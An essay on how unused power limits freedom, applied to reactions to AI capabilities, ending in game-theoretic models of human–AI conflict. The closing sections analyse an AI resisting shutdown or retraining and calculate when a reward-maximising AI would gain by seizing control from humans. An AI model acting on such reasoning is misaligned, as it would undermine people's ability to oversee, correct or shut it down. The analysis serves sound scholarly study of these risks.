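Suppose the councillors agreed with the factory owner all along, so his power never changed a vote. He could still have punished the town if they had disagreed. Some philosophers think this alone makes the townspeople less free. Others think unused power matters only because of its effects, such as fear and flattery, or because its holder may one day use it.

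### The kindly slave-owner

The view that unused power takes away freedom belongs to republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on the will of a master however much latitude the master allowed. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the most influential modern version. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, argues roughly as follows:

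1. People interfere with someone's choice when they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, deceive the person about it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things.
2. If somebody can interfere at will and nothing checks them, the other person can choose as she likes only while they allow it.
3. Someone who needs another's permission to choose is not free in that choice, even if the permission always comes.
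4. So an unchecked power to interfere makes others unfree, whether or not its holder ever uses it.

Pettit calls this kind of power domination. The third premise is the controversial one, and its main support is the example of a slave with a kindly master. She travels, speaks and works as she pleases, but only because he lets her, and he could change his mind at any time. Most people would hesitate to call her free.

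Pettit limits the claim to the choices that matter most for living well in a society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He does not count trivial penalties. Protection need not be perfect, as long as people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear what the other could do to them. The holder must also know about the power, though the person subject to it need not.

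The slave may flatter her master, hedge her opinions and keep quiet to stay in his favor. Researchers can test this claim about behavior, as they have tested whether surveillance makes people censor themselves. Pettit also makes a moral claim, that depending on the master is bad for the slave even if it doesn't change what she says or does.

The two claims differ in the case of an employee who discovers on the day she retires that her employer could always have dismissed her for her political opinions. She had never heard of this power and never held anything back. If unused power is harmful only because it changes behavior, it did her no harm. Pettit would say that she was less free than she thought. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because the power did not change her conduct.

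### Counting what a person can do

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the ordinary idea of freedom, as the absence of interference, already covers what worries republicans. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010), Kramer argues that we should measure freedom by the combinations of things a person can do, not by each action separately.

Suppose a slave can flatter her master in the morning or not, and can visit her sister in the afternoon or not. That makes four combinations. If he would forbid the visit whenever she failed to flatter him, she cannot both skip the flattery and visit her sister, which leaves her with three. She has lost some freedom even if she flatters him every day and he never forbids anything.

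Carter and Kramer also take account of how likely the interference is. On their measure, as Carter and Shnayderman describe it in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (2018), a person has less freedom the more likely it is that somebody would stop her if she tried to do something. In a simplified version, if there is a 30% chance that the master would forbid the visit, that combination counts as 0.7 and the slave's total is 3.7. With a kinder master and a 1% chance, her total is 3.99. If he would certainly never interfere, it is 4, the same as if she had no master.

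Carter concludes that the two sides will give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, although they define freedom differently. They disagree most clearly about powerful people who are almost certain not to interfere. Kramer imagines a recluse strong enough to exploit everyone around him but far too diffident to want to. His neighbors do not adjust their behavior to please him, and Kramer finds it absurd to say that he has severely reduced their freedom.

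### Pettit's answer

Pettit accepts that people have more reason to worry as interference becomes more likely. But he thinks someone in another's power has a separate reason to object, however unlikely the interference is. Lovett and Pettit (2019) add in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that republicans do care about probability, specifically how likely a person would be to escape interference if the powerful party wanted to interfere.

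Suppose a woman is enslaved to a master who has a 1% chance of turning hostile, and nothing would stop him if he did. A free woman has a neighbor with a 10% chance of turning hostile, but the law would stop him nine times out of ten. Each woman faces a 1% chance of interference, so by Carter and Kramer's measure the two threats are equal if they concern the same actions. For Pettit, the slave is much worse off, because she has no protection if her master's wishes change.

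It is hard to say whether this difference matters in itself. The slave example seems to favor Pettit, but slavery is wrong for many reasons, as the philosopher Jake Zuehl points out in a passage that Pettit quotes. A kindly master can still sell the slave, and other people will help bring her back if she runs away. The recluse has no such claim on his neighbors, which may be why they seem free and the slave does not. Boccacci (2023) instead holds, in *Domination and Freedom*, that domination lowers the value of a person's freedom, not its amount.

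### Whether everyone is in somebody's power

If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would be free. Carter and Shnayderman give the example of a man who takes a nap although his wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife. She is very unlikely to do so, but a kindly master is also very unlikely to use his power. Pettit can reply that the wife would face punishment and the master would not, so only the master's power is unchecked.

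Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could do it together. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, because only their goodwill protects him. Almost everyone likewise lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces, and the police and the army are made up of such people too. If Simpson is right, the republican ideal of freedom is unattainable.

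Pettit can't easily reply that people who have not yet joined forces have no power, because he relies on citizens to stop the government from dominating them. In the last resort, they do this through their ability to rise up together, which they hardly ever use. Simpson argues that if unorganized citizens have this power over the government, they have a similar power over any individual, and if they don't, the government dominates everybody. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's decency.

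Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully. Suppose two of them want to, but neither knows about the other and they have no plan. They can't attack her together as things stand, so they do not dominate her. A group has this kind of power only if its members would know of each other's wish to act and would know how to act on it.

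In a café in the segregated South, each white customer knew that if he told a Black customer to leave, the other white customers would back him. Lovett and Pettit say that the white customers dominated the Black customer even if nobody spoke. They hope that citizens of a healthy democracy have the same kind of shared knowledge about resisting an abusive government, but not about attacking a random person.

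This answer works well for strangers in a park, but less well for the three masters, who could probably organize themselves quickly. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters. They attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire a joint power, which they may not yet have. So for groups that have not formed, Lovett and Pettit judge the danger largely by its probability, as Carter and Kramer do for every kind of power.

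Simpson also considers whether social norms could protect people without making them depend on anyone's will. He doubts it, because disapproval alone does not stop every thief, so somebody has to be willing to impose penalties. He suggests in passing that machines might one day provide such protection. But anyone who controlled the machines would have power over the people they protected.

### Power or inferiority

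Niko Kolodny, another critic of Pettit, thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In his view, people have a claim not to be beneath another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes the theory, unequal power makes someone inferior in this way only if it shows in the relationship. It can show when the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, for example by accepting gifts meant to placate him. It can also show when the weaker person submits, which includes feeling grateful that the stronger person has not used the power. The inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

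This theory gives a plausible verdict on Kramer's recluse, who neither uses nor welcomes his strength and whose neighbors do not defer to him. It also explains why gratitude to a kindly master seems degrading. But Pettit thinks it makes the problem too easy to solve. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed toward her and regretting his power, even though she would still depend on his goodwill. Nora could also solve it by becoming indifferent or defiant, so she might be to blame if she did not.

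The theories also differ about organizations. Kolodny holds that a person cannot rank below a collective body, so a worker could be inferior to a steel company's managers but not to the company itself. Pettit holds that the company itself can dominate the worker.

### Responsibility for effects that nobody sought

The factory owner may not know that the councillors are afraid of him. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, the political theorists Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes debate who is responsible when people's choices are limited and nobody meant to limit them. Lukes argues that we call people powerful largely to hold them responsible. He includes people who never use their power, do not intend its effects, or fail to act. For him, responsibility depends on whether they could have made a difference by acting otherwise.

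Hayward replies that this leaves out some of the most serious limits on people's freedom. In the twentieth century, many white families left American cities for the suburbs, looking for low taxes and good public services. Together they eroded the tax base of the cities they left, where many of the remaining residents were poor and Black. Few people would blame any one family for this.

Government policy had encouraged the move. For about three decades, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing, but less than 2% of them went to African Americans. Hayward therefore wants to use the language of power for laws and institutions as well as for people. She thinks everyone who takes part in such an arrangement shares a political responsibility to help change it, even if none of them is at fault.

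Lukes worries that powerful people will excuse themselves by blaming the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, senior Pentagon officials said that the Constitution had limited what they could do. But a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request and sent help.

The two approaches fit different stages of the factory owner's case. While he has no way of knowing that the councillors are afraid, it is hard to blame him, but people can still object to the town's depending so heavily on one employer. Pettit allows for such complaints and would address them to the state, because it could remedy the problem. Once the owner learns of the fear, he could do something about it himself, so by Lukes's standard he is responsible if he says nothing.

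### Disclaiming, limiting or giving up a power

The owner's simplest option is to promise not to punish the town. If the councillors believe him, they will stop holding back. Carter and Kramer would count the promise as a gain in freedom if it makes punishment less likely. But for Pettit, the councillors remain as dependent on the owner as before, because he could break the promise at will.

In Pettit's theory, someone who has the power to interfere with a person does not dominate that person if he or she controls how the power is used. Simpson gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she is interfering on his terms. An employer could similarly agree to dismiss people only after a hearing before someone the staff helped choose. It could still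 remove bad workers, but it could no longer dismiss people on a whim.

The kindly slave-owner has no such reason to keep any of his power, and on either Pettit's or Kolodny's view he should free his slaves. Torvald's position is harder, because he can't repeal the marriage laws. He can treat Nora as an equal and campaign for reform, but only a change in the law would end her dependence on his goodwill while they remain married.

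Giving up a power can also leave other people worse off. A president who renounced the veto would have less power over Congress, but citizens who relied on him to block bad laws would lose that protection. The case for giving up a power is therefore strongest when the power protects nobody else and its holder could use it against people who cannot check it.

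## How people and institutions react to what AI is believed able to do

Nobody can give up a power they don't have, but other people may still react as if the power were real, like a stranger who halts for a sentry with an empty gun. People can easily make this mistake about AI, because its abilities change quickly and most people know them only from company and newspaper reports.

### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

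*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the main task, participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing.

Before choosing, participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only that box, and was empty if it had predicted that they would take both boxes. They did not know the prediction, and their choice could not change what was in the boxes.

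| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The task is a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either column, so leaving Box A behind seems foolish. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee her choice may reason that the $3 will be there only if she takes Box B alone. This is called evidential reasoning, because she treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

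Other participants faced the same boxes but read that a random device had determined the contents. In the third study, people instead imagined everyday situations with a similar structure, such as applying for work on a freelancing site. The table shows how many gave up the guaranteed gain.

| Study | With an AI prediction | In the comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 26% (random wheel) |
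| 2, without any interaction beforehand | 45% | 15% (random generator) |
| 2, after chatting with the AI or trying the generator | 42% | 15% (random generator) |
| 3, imagined situations | 27% | 11% (no prediction), 37% (human expert) |

Across the first two studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high when people thought an AI had made a prediction. Odds compare the people who gave up the dollar with those who didn't, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. In the second study, for example, a little under three times as many did.

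No AI made predictions in either study. In the first, the software treated everyone as if they would take only Box B. In one version of the second, a chatbot asked people about their purchases and attitude to risk, and was instructed to end by saying it knew what they would do next. The chatbot made no clear difference, so merely mentioning an AI prediction seems to have been enough.

What people believed about the AI is less clear. If a participant reasons evidentially and thinks the AI has a chance r of being right, she expects an average of 3r dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − r) dollars from taking both. Taking only Box B is better for her only if r is above two thirds. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% or 63% on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who gave up the dollar were also not clearly more confident in the AI than those who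 kept it.

Naito and Shirado therefore think it also matters how strongly a person expects to act as she had anticipated, a trait they did not measure directly. Ignorance about AI is an unlikely explanation, since people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to give up the dollar.

In the fourth study, participants made the choice five times, seeing the result each time. For half of them, the "AI" always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. In the last round, 31% still took only Box B. Participants making their fifth choice had seen at most four failed predictions, and only if they had taken Box B alone every time, though Naito and Shirado describe the effect as surviving five. Their comparison with the 15% who took only Box B with a random generator is also imperfect, because those participants were in the second study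 and chose only once.

Human experts had a larger effect than AI in the imagined situations, so people may react this way to anyone who seems able to predict them. The studies also involved predictions without threats, since nobody wanted the participants to take one box or two, and nobody would have punished them for their choice. The results show that people will give up a small gain because of a predictive ability they have only assumed. They don't show how people behave when they fear AI or have much more than a dollar to lose.

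### Regulators and Claude Mythos Preview

Governments and banks had far more to lose in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. The company withheld the model from the public and first gave access to a few large companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became available.

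US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury on Tuesday, April 7. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they called the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning a meeting with bank and insurance executives.

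On April 16, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) described dread about Mythos among policymakers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, although the war in the Middle East took up most of their time.

All these steps came before any publicly known use of Mythos to attack a bank. The officials were preparing for what someone might do with the model, and the evidence came mainly from Anthropic's own tests. None of the company's examples concerned a bank's systems. The closest was a flaw in a web browser that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

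The officials mainly feared that people would misuse the model, and Bloomberg describes their worry as one about its power in hackers' hands. Anthropic did say that Mythos had found one way of reading browser data "fully autonomously", but this means that it worked without step-by-step help, not that it had decided to attack anyone. MITRE's *Server Software Component*, an entry in a public catalog of hacking techniques, lists a real case of misuse. An attacker targeted and broke into Mexican government systems, and instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to plant a hidden control program on a public website.

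This difference affects which precautions make sense. A company can reduce the danger from hackers by choosing its customers carefully and giving defenders a head start. Those steps do little about a model that might act against its users' wishes, because such a model could do harm even while working for a trustworthy bank. To guard against that, a company would have to restrict what the model can reach and watch what it does, including on the company's own computers.

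Regulators also had to decide how far to trust Anthropic's account. A company can gain customers and prestige by convincing people that its model is extraordinarily powerful, but withholding the model means losing sales, which makes that decision more convincing than a press release. Anthropic had also published some of its findings, and JPMorgan and the other early users could try the model themselves. Banks without access had to rely mostly on what others told them.

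It is hard to say who was reacting to whom. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Bloomberg described the limited release as Anthropic's own prudence. The company had talked to officials about the model's abilities before releasing it, so it may have held back partly because it expected them to object. The order of the public announcements can't settle this, because a company can respond to an objection before anyone makes it, just as legislators can weaken a bill months before a veto they expect.

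The meetings took little effort and were probably sensible. If Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said, the banks needed time to prepare, and if it wasn't, they still had good reason to look for weaknesses that other hackers or models might find. The restricted release had greater drawbacks than the meetings. It protected everyone from some misuse, but small banks and volunteer programmers could not use the model to repair their own software. How much they benefited depended on how well the early users fixed the systems everybody shares.

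### Closing websites in October 2026

Events that autumn showed that AI could help people find very serious flaws in common software. Researchers at two security firms, Calif and Wiz, used advanced AI models to find a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites by one estimate. The flaws, which security specialists called PHP2Shell, let an attacker take control of a server.

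Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, quotes Wiz as saying that the underlying flaws were decades old. Exploiting them took a chain of steps almost too complex for human researchers, and AI models made it much easier. For decades nobody closed a website because of the flaws, since nobody knew about them. Website owners reacted once they found out, much as some readers avoided articles about terrorism only after learning of surveillance already under way.

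PHP's developers had planned to publish the flaws and a complete fix later in October, but details leaked on Tuesday, October 20, and they rushed out the fix the next day. According to Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organizations that could not install the fix immediately to consider going offline. Finland shut down its government's public web services, the Dutch cybersecurity agency closed its own website, and several BBC program pages became unavailable. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took down some of its systems as a precaution. On October 22, the British government ordered dozens of official sites offline to protect data, according to McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026).

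Unlike the banks in April, these organizations acted after attacks had begun. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the fix. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses, and attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had set up to attract them. But there were still no publicly confirmed victims. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the link.

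Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, and that the attacks had compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. The fear of real attacks was therefore justified, even though the mass break-ins many people expected had not happened.

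The closures may have prevented some break-ins, so a low number of victims does not prove that the closures were unnecessary. Decoy servers help show whether attackers could have broken in without the closures, because their owners deliberately leave them open to attack. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on its network of sensors in the week after the fix. Only two succeeded, both on October 28 from the same address. Not all the sensors would have been vulnerable, so this is not a true success rate, but it suggests that most attackers did not yet have a working method.

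The security firm Trail of Bits had built but not released an exploit that its chief executive said worked against ordinary servers. If criminals had developed something similar in the first few days, open websites would have been in much more danger than the early figures suggest.

Closing a website for a day makes sense when the expected loss from a break-in is greater than the loss from being offline. Suppose a museum would lose 2 units from a day offline and 500 from a break-in. It should close its site if it thinks the chance of a break-in that day is above 0.4%, so closing can be the right decision even if 99 out of 100 such alarms come to nothing. A site through which people claim welfare benefits might lose 50 units from a day offline. With the same loss from a break-in, it should close only if the chance is above 10%.

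The disruption was brief for organizations that could install the fix quickly. Wikimedia marked its emergency maintenance as complete at 00:30 UTC on October 22 (EconoTimes, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*, 2026), less than eleven hours after the flaws appeared in the public register of vulnerabilities. Short closures like this were probably prudent. Ordering whole groups of sites offline is harder to defend if some of them provided urgent services and were not vulnerable, although officials may not have had time to check each one. The industry was still arguing about the response in December, when Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether it had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

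It is also uncertain how much of this was a reaction to AI. A severe flaw in software that most websites use is frightening no matter who might exploit it. In December 2021, well before AI models could do work of this kind, Quebec closed almost 4,000 government websites over Log4Shell, a flaw in another common piece of software. AI probably made the alarm more urgent, because Wiz reported that it had adapted working exploits to several applications within hours, and owners who expected attackers to do the same had less time to install the fix. But most owners would have received the same advice if they had feared only skilled human hackers.

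### A supplier that could change its models

In the PHP case, people feared what attackers might do with AI. The US Department of Defense has objected to what Anthropic might do to its own product, and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In April, as Bloomberg noted, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the label while the case continued. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026.

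The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority of the court accepted that argument.

The argument resembles Pettit's objection to the kindly slave-owner, though a powerful government is a very different kind of dependent. A military that relies on a model has to trust the company that maintains the model, and may dislike this even if the company has always behaved well. But the ability to change the model can't by itself explain why the government singled out Anthropic, since any supplier that updates its software could change how the software works. Officials seem to have expected Anthropic to be more willing to use that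 ability. By asking for limits on two uses, Anthropic gave them a reason to think that it might one day try to enforce those limits.

Another possible explanation is that the government was punishing Anthropic for something it had said, not protecting itself from something the company could do. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Both motives could also have been present. One way to tell them apart would be to see how officials treat a supplier that has the same control over its models but has never asked for restrictions.

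The ruling still stood in mid-November, after Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. While it stands, it gives other suppliers a reason to be careful. A company that wants military contracts may decide not to ask for limits on how the government uses its products, and there would be no dispute for anyone to observe. The military would gain more dependable suppliers but hear fewer warnings from the people who know the technology best.

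### Students who avoid computer science

Some students may be reacting to what they think AI will be able to do by the time they graduate. Computer science enrollment at American colleges has recently fallen, faster in graduate programs than in undergraduate ones, while undergraduate enrollment across all fields has risen slightly.

A small change in expectations could have a large effect on a choice like this. Suppose a student values a nursing degree at 70, and a computer science degree at 100 if she finds a programming job afterward and 20 if she doesn't. She will choose computer science if she puts her chance of finding a programming job above 62.5%. If news about AI lowers her estimate from 65% to 60%, she will choose nursing instead.

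But enrollment figures don't record why students made their choices. Students who notice that recent graduates can't find work are responding to the present job market, not anticipating a future one. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but also because they hired too many people a few years earlier or because borrowing has become more expensive. Enrollment in computer science also fell after the dot-com crash of 2000, when nobody thought AI was about to replace programmers. The larger fall in graduate programs may partly reflect visa rules, since many of those students come from abroad. Some students may have moved to new degrees in AI or data science.

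The slight rise in total enrollment rules out a general loss of interest in college, but it does not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could learn more by asking applicants what they expect AI to do and then tracking their choices, or by comparing computer science with subjects that seem equally exposed to AI but still have plenty of entry-level jobs. If students were leaving those subjects too, anticipation would be a better explanation than the current job market.

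It is reasonable to think that beliefs about AI have discouraged some students, but there is no good estimate yet of how many. It is also unclear whether those students were wrong, since some may have overestimated AI and given up a good career, while others may have judged it correctly and avoided a serious mistake. Their decisions also affect each other. If many people leave the field and AI needs more human help than they expected, those who stayed will be in short supply.

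### What exaggerated abilities can do

People who exaggerate a danger may get the precautions they want, but they make later warnings less effective. Suppose the museum closes its website for three alarms, none of which leads to any known attack. If its staff then put the chance of a break-in at 0.2%, they will ignore the fourth alarm, even if the true chance is 5%. Security companies that announce attacks they can't confirm also help make later warnings less effective. Palo Alto Networks reduced the damage by withdrawing its statement within two days.

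Exaggerating what an AI can do can have useful effects. A criminal who wrongly thinks that a bank's AI will detect any intrusion may leave the bank alone, but this deterrent works only until somebody tests it. The same belief could make the bank's staff careless, if they assume that the AI will catch whatever they miss, and it could make honest people hold back from saying things that no program was set up to detect.

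Naito and Shirado's experiments suggest a further danger, that a useless system can come to look accurate. In the fourth study, the predictions never changed, but the share of correct predictions rose from 51% to 59% over the five rounds. Most of the improvement came from people who the "AI" always predicted would take both boxes. As they got tired of finding Box B empty, more of them took both.

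One of the imagined situations shows how an organization might benefit from this. A job applicant has finished her interviews with one company and been invited to interview at another she likes just as much. The first company says that it has used AI to predict which candidates will interview elsewhere, and that it has made offers only to those it expects will not. Its decision is already final, so she gains nothing by declining the other interview, but some people in her position would decline anyway. The company would then face less competition for its candidates even if the AI were worthless. If it checked its records, it would find that many of the candidates it had called loyal had indeed not interviewed with its rivals.

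## Pre-emption, concealment and reassurance when AI could shift the balance of power

Banks and website owners reacted to AI by protecting their own systems. A government that expects AI to make a rival much stronger might instead attack the rival first, and people who expect to lose control of an AI might shut it down while they still can. Both would be preventive actions, meant to stop a rival or an AI from gaining a capacity it might later use.

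### Attacking a rival that has done nothing

War is wasteful, so there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and the political scientist Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why two governments may fight anyway when one of them is growing stronger.

Suppose two countries, North and South, have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. Each would lose 20 in a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. North would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but South is building up its army, and North's chance will fall to 30% next year.

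If North attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120, and South can expect 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. If North waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year, fighting would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to North, so South will offer it 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110, which is less than 120, so North attacks.

Both would be better off if South gave North 100 this year and 30 next year, leaving North with 130 and South with 70. South would willingly promise this today, but next year it will have no reason to hand over more than 10, and North knows it. This is a commitment problem, and it arises even though neither country is bluffing or has misjudged the other, and South has threatened nobody.

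North would wait if the shift were small enough. If North still had an even chance of winning next year, for example, South would have to offer it 30, and waiting would be worth 130. North would also wait if a war cost each side 50, because attacking now would then be worth only 90.

### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to ask whether humans and AI could end up in a similar position. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out long-term plans and do most valuable work better than people. They expect such systems to have goals that only partly match their owners'. A company would rather run an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has a reason to switch off or retrain the less aligned AI. That AI has a reason to resist, because either action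 would stop it from pursuing its current goals.

In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. Switching off or retraining an AI counts as an attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

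The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on their order. If a surprise attack were worth 2,500, each side would attack only if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because in this model it expects humans to shut it down even if it behaves well.

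Giving AIs a legal right not to be switched off would not help much either. It could work with the payoffs above, because humans could make an AI work mostly for them but treat it well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to it, which would leave them 3,500. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it would need and still do better than by leaving it alone. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and would be especially tempted to if they thought AI was growing stronger. Salib and Goldstein compare this temptation to the preventive motives that arguably led to the Peloponnesian War and the First World War.

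### Trading with AI

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

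This argument is ingenious, but it leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, which is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each side values the next exchange at 99% of the present one, an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3 / 0.01 = 300. The total passes 5,000 only if each side values the next exchange at more than 99.94% of the present one. Larger exchanges would lower that threshold, but nothing in the model gives a reason to expect them.

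Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. If one side expects the other to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game where peace is possible but each side has to trust the other.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side still had something the other wanted.

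Salib and Goldstein think an AI that was better than humans at everything might still want to trade with them, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 than to give up $500 of legal work. Salib and Goldstein admit that the most powerful AIs might need nothing from humans, and their proposal is not meant for those AIs.

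### When seizing control would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI that cares only about its own reward would gain by taking control from humans. Suppose the AI earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running, and values a reward at the next step at 99% of the same reward now. Suppose also that at each step there is a 1% chance that humans will shut it down for good.

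If the AI cooperates, its expected reward is

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25

If it seizes control, it earns nothing at this step but 1 at every later step, with no risk of shutdown. That is worth

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99

Seizing control therefore pays if it costs the AI less than 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which may make it look far more attractive than it is. Suppose instead that it succeeds 70% of the time, that the AI bears the cost either way, and that humans shut the AI down if it fails. The attempt is then worth 69.3 before subtracting the cost. The table shows the highest cost at which the attempt would still be worthwhile for the AI.

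| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost if success is certain | Highest cost if success is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | Never pays |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 | 19.05 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 | 52.5 |

If the chance of shutdown were 1%, an AI with less than about a 51% chance of success would do better to cooperate, even if the attempt had no downside besides the risk of failure. But an AI that expected its chances to improve might wait, which would give humans a reason to act early, as North did. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting helped the AI.

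The table also shows that if nervous humans raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 5%, they make seizing control more attractive to the AI, which gives them more reason to be nervous. In a second model, Saklakov lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If they know the AI would gain from a takeover, they shut it down. Peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting and humans know this. If they don't know, they may shut down a harmless AI. An AI with a strong enough aversion to harming people would always be worse off fighting, because it would weigh that harm against anything it gained.

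### Worse terms without an attack

An AI might be able to make people worse off without attacking anyone. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans and AI as two parties dividing resources. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems act as if they had goals, and makes no claim about what they feel or want.

Suppose an AI with all the world's resources and full human cooperation could produce 100 units of whatever it aims at. Without human cooperation, it could produce only 80. Its independence, θ, is then 0.8. If it doesn't care about humans, it will give them at most 20% of the resources, because if it kept less than 80%, it would produce more without their cooperation.

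Humans might also be able to do damage if the two sides failed to agree. Mohseni writes γ for this damage as a share of the AI's full output. If they could destroy 20 units, γ is 0.2, and the AI would produce only 60 without an agreement, so it would give up as much as 40% of the resources to get one. An AI that doesn't care about humans will therefore leave them as well off as before AI only if the share they need for that is below

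1 − θ + γ

Suppose humans need 30%. They can get by with less than they had before because AI makes resources more productive. With θ at 0.8 and γ at 0, the limit is 20%, so no agreement can give them enough. With γ at 0.2, the limit is 40%, so an agreement could give them enough, but might not. The damage humans can do also matters less as AI becomes more productive. If they can still destroy 20 units but the AI can now produce 1,000, γ falls to 0.02 and the limit falls to 22%.

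Humans could still end up worse off without either side attacking the other, even if an agreement could give them enough, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if talks failed. Suppose their lives were worth 100 to them before AI but would be worth only 60 if talks failed, because the AI would outbid them for land and energy. They would then accept 61. An AI with enough bargaining power could offer them little more than that, unless it had to give them more to keep their labor and institutions working.

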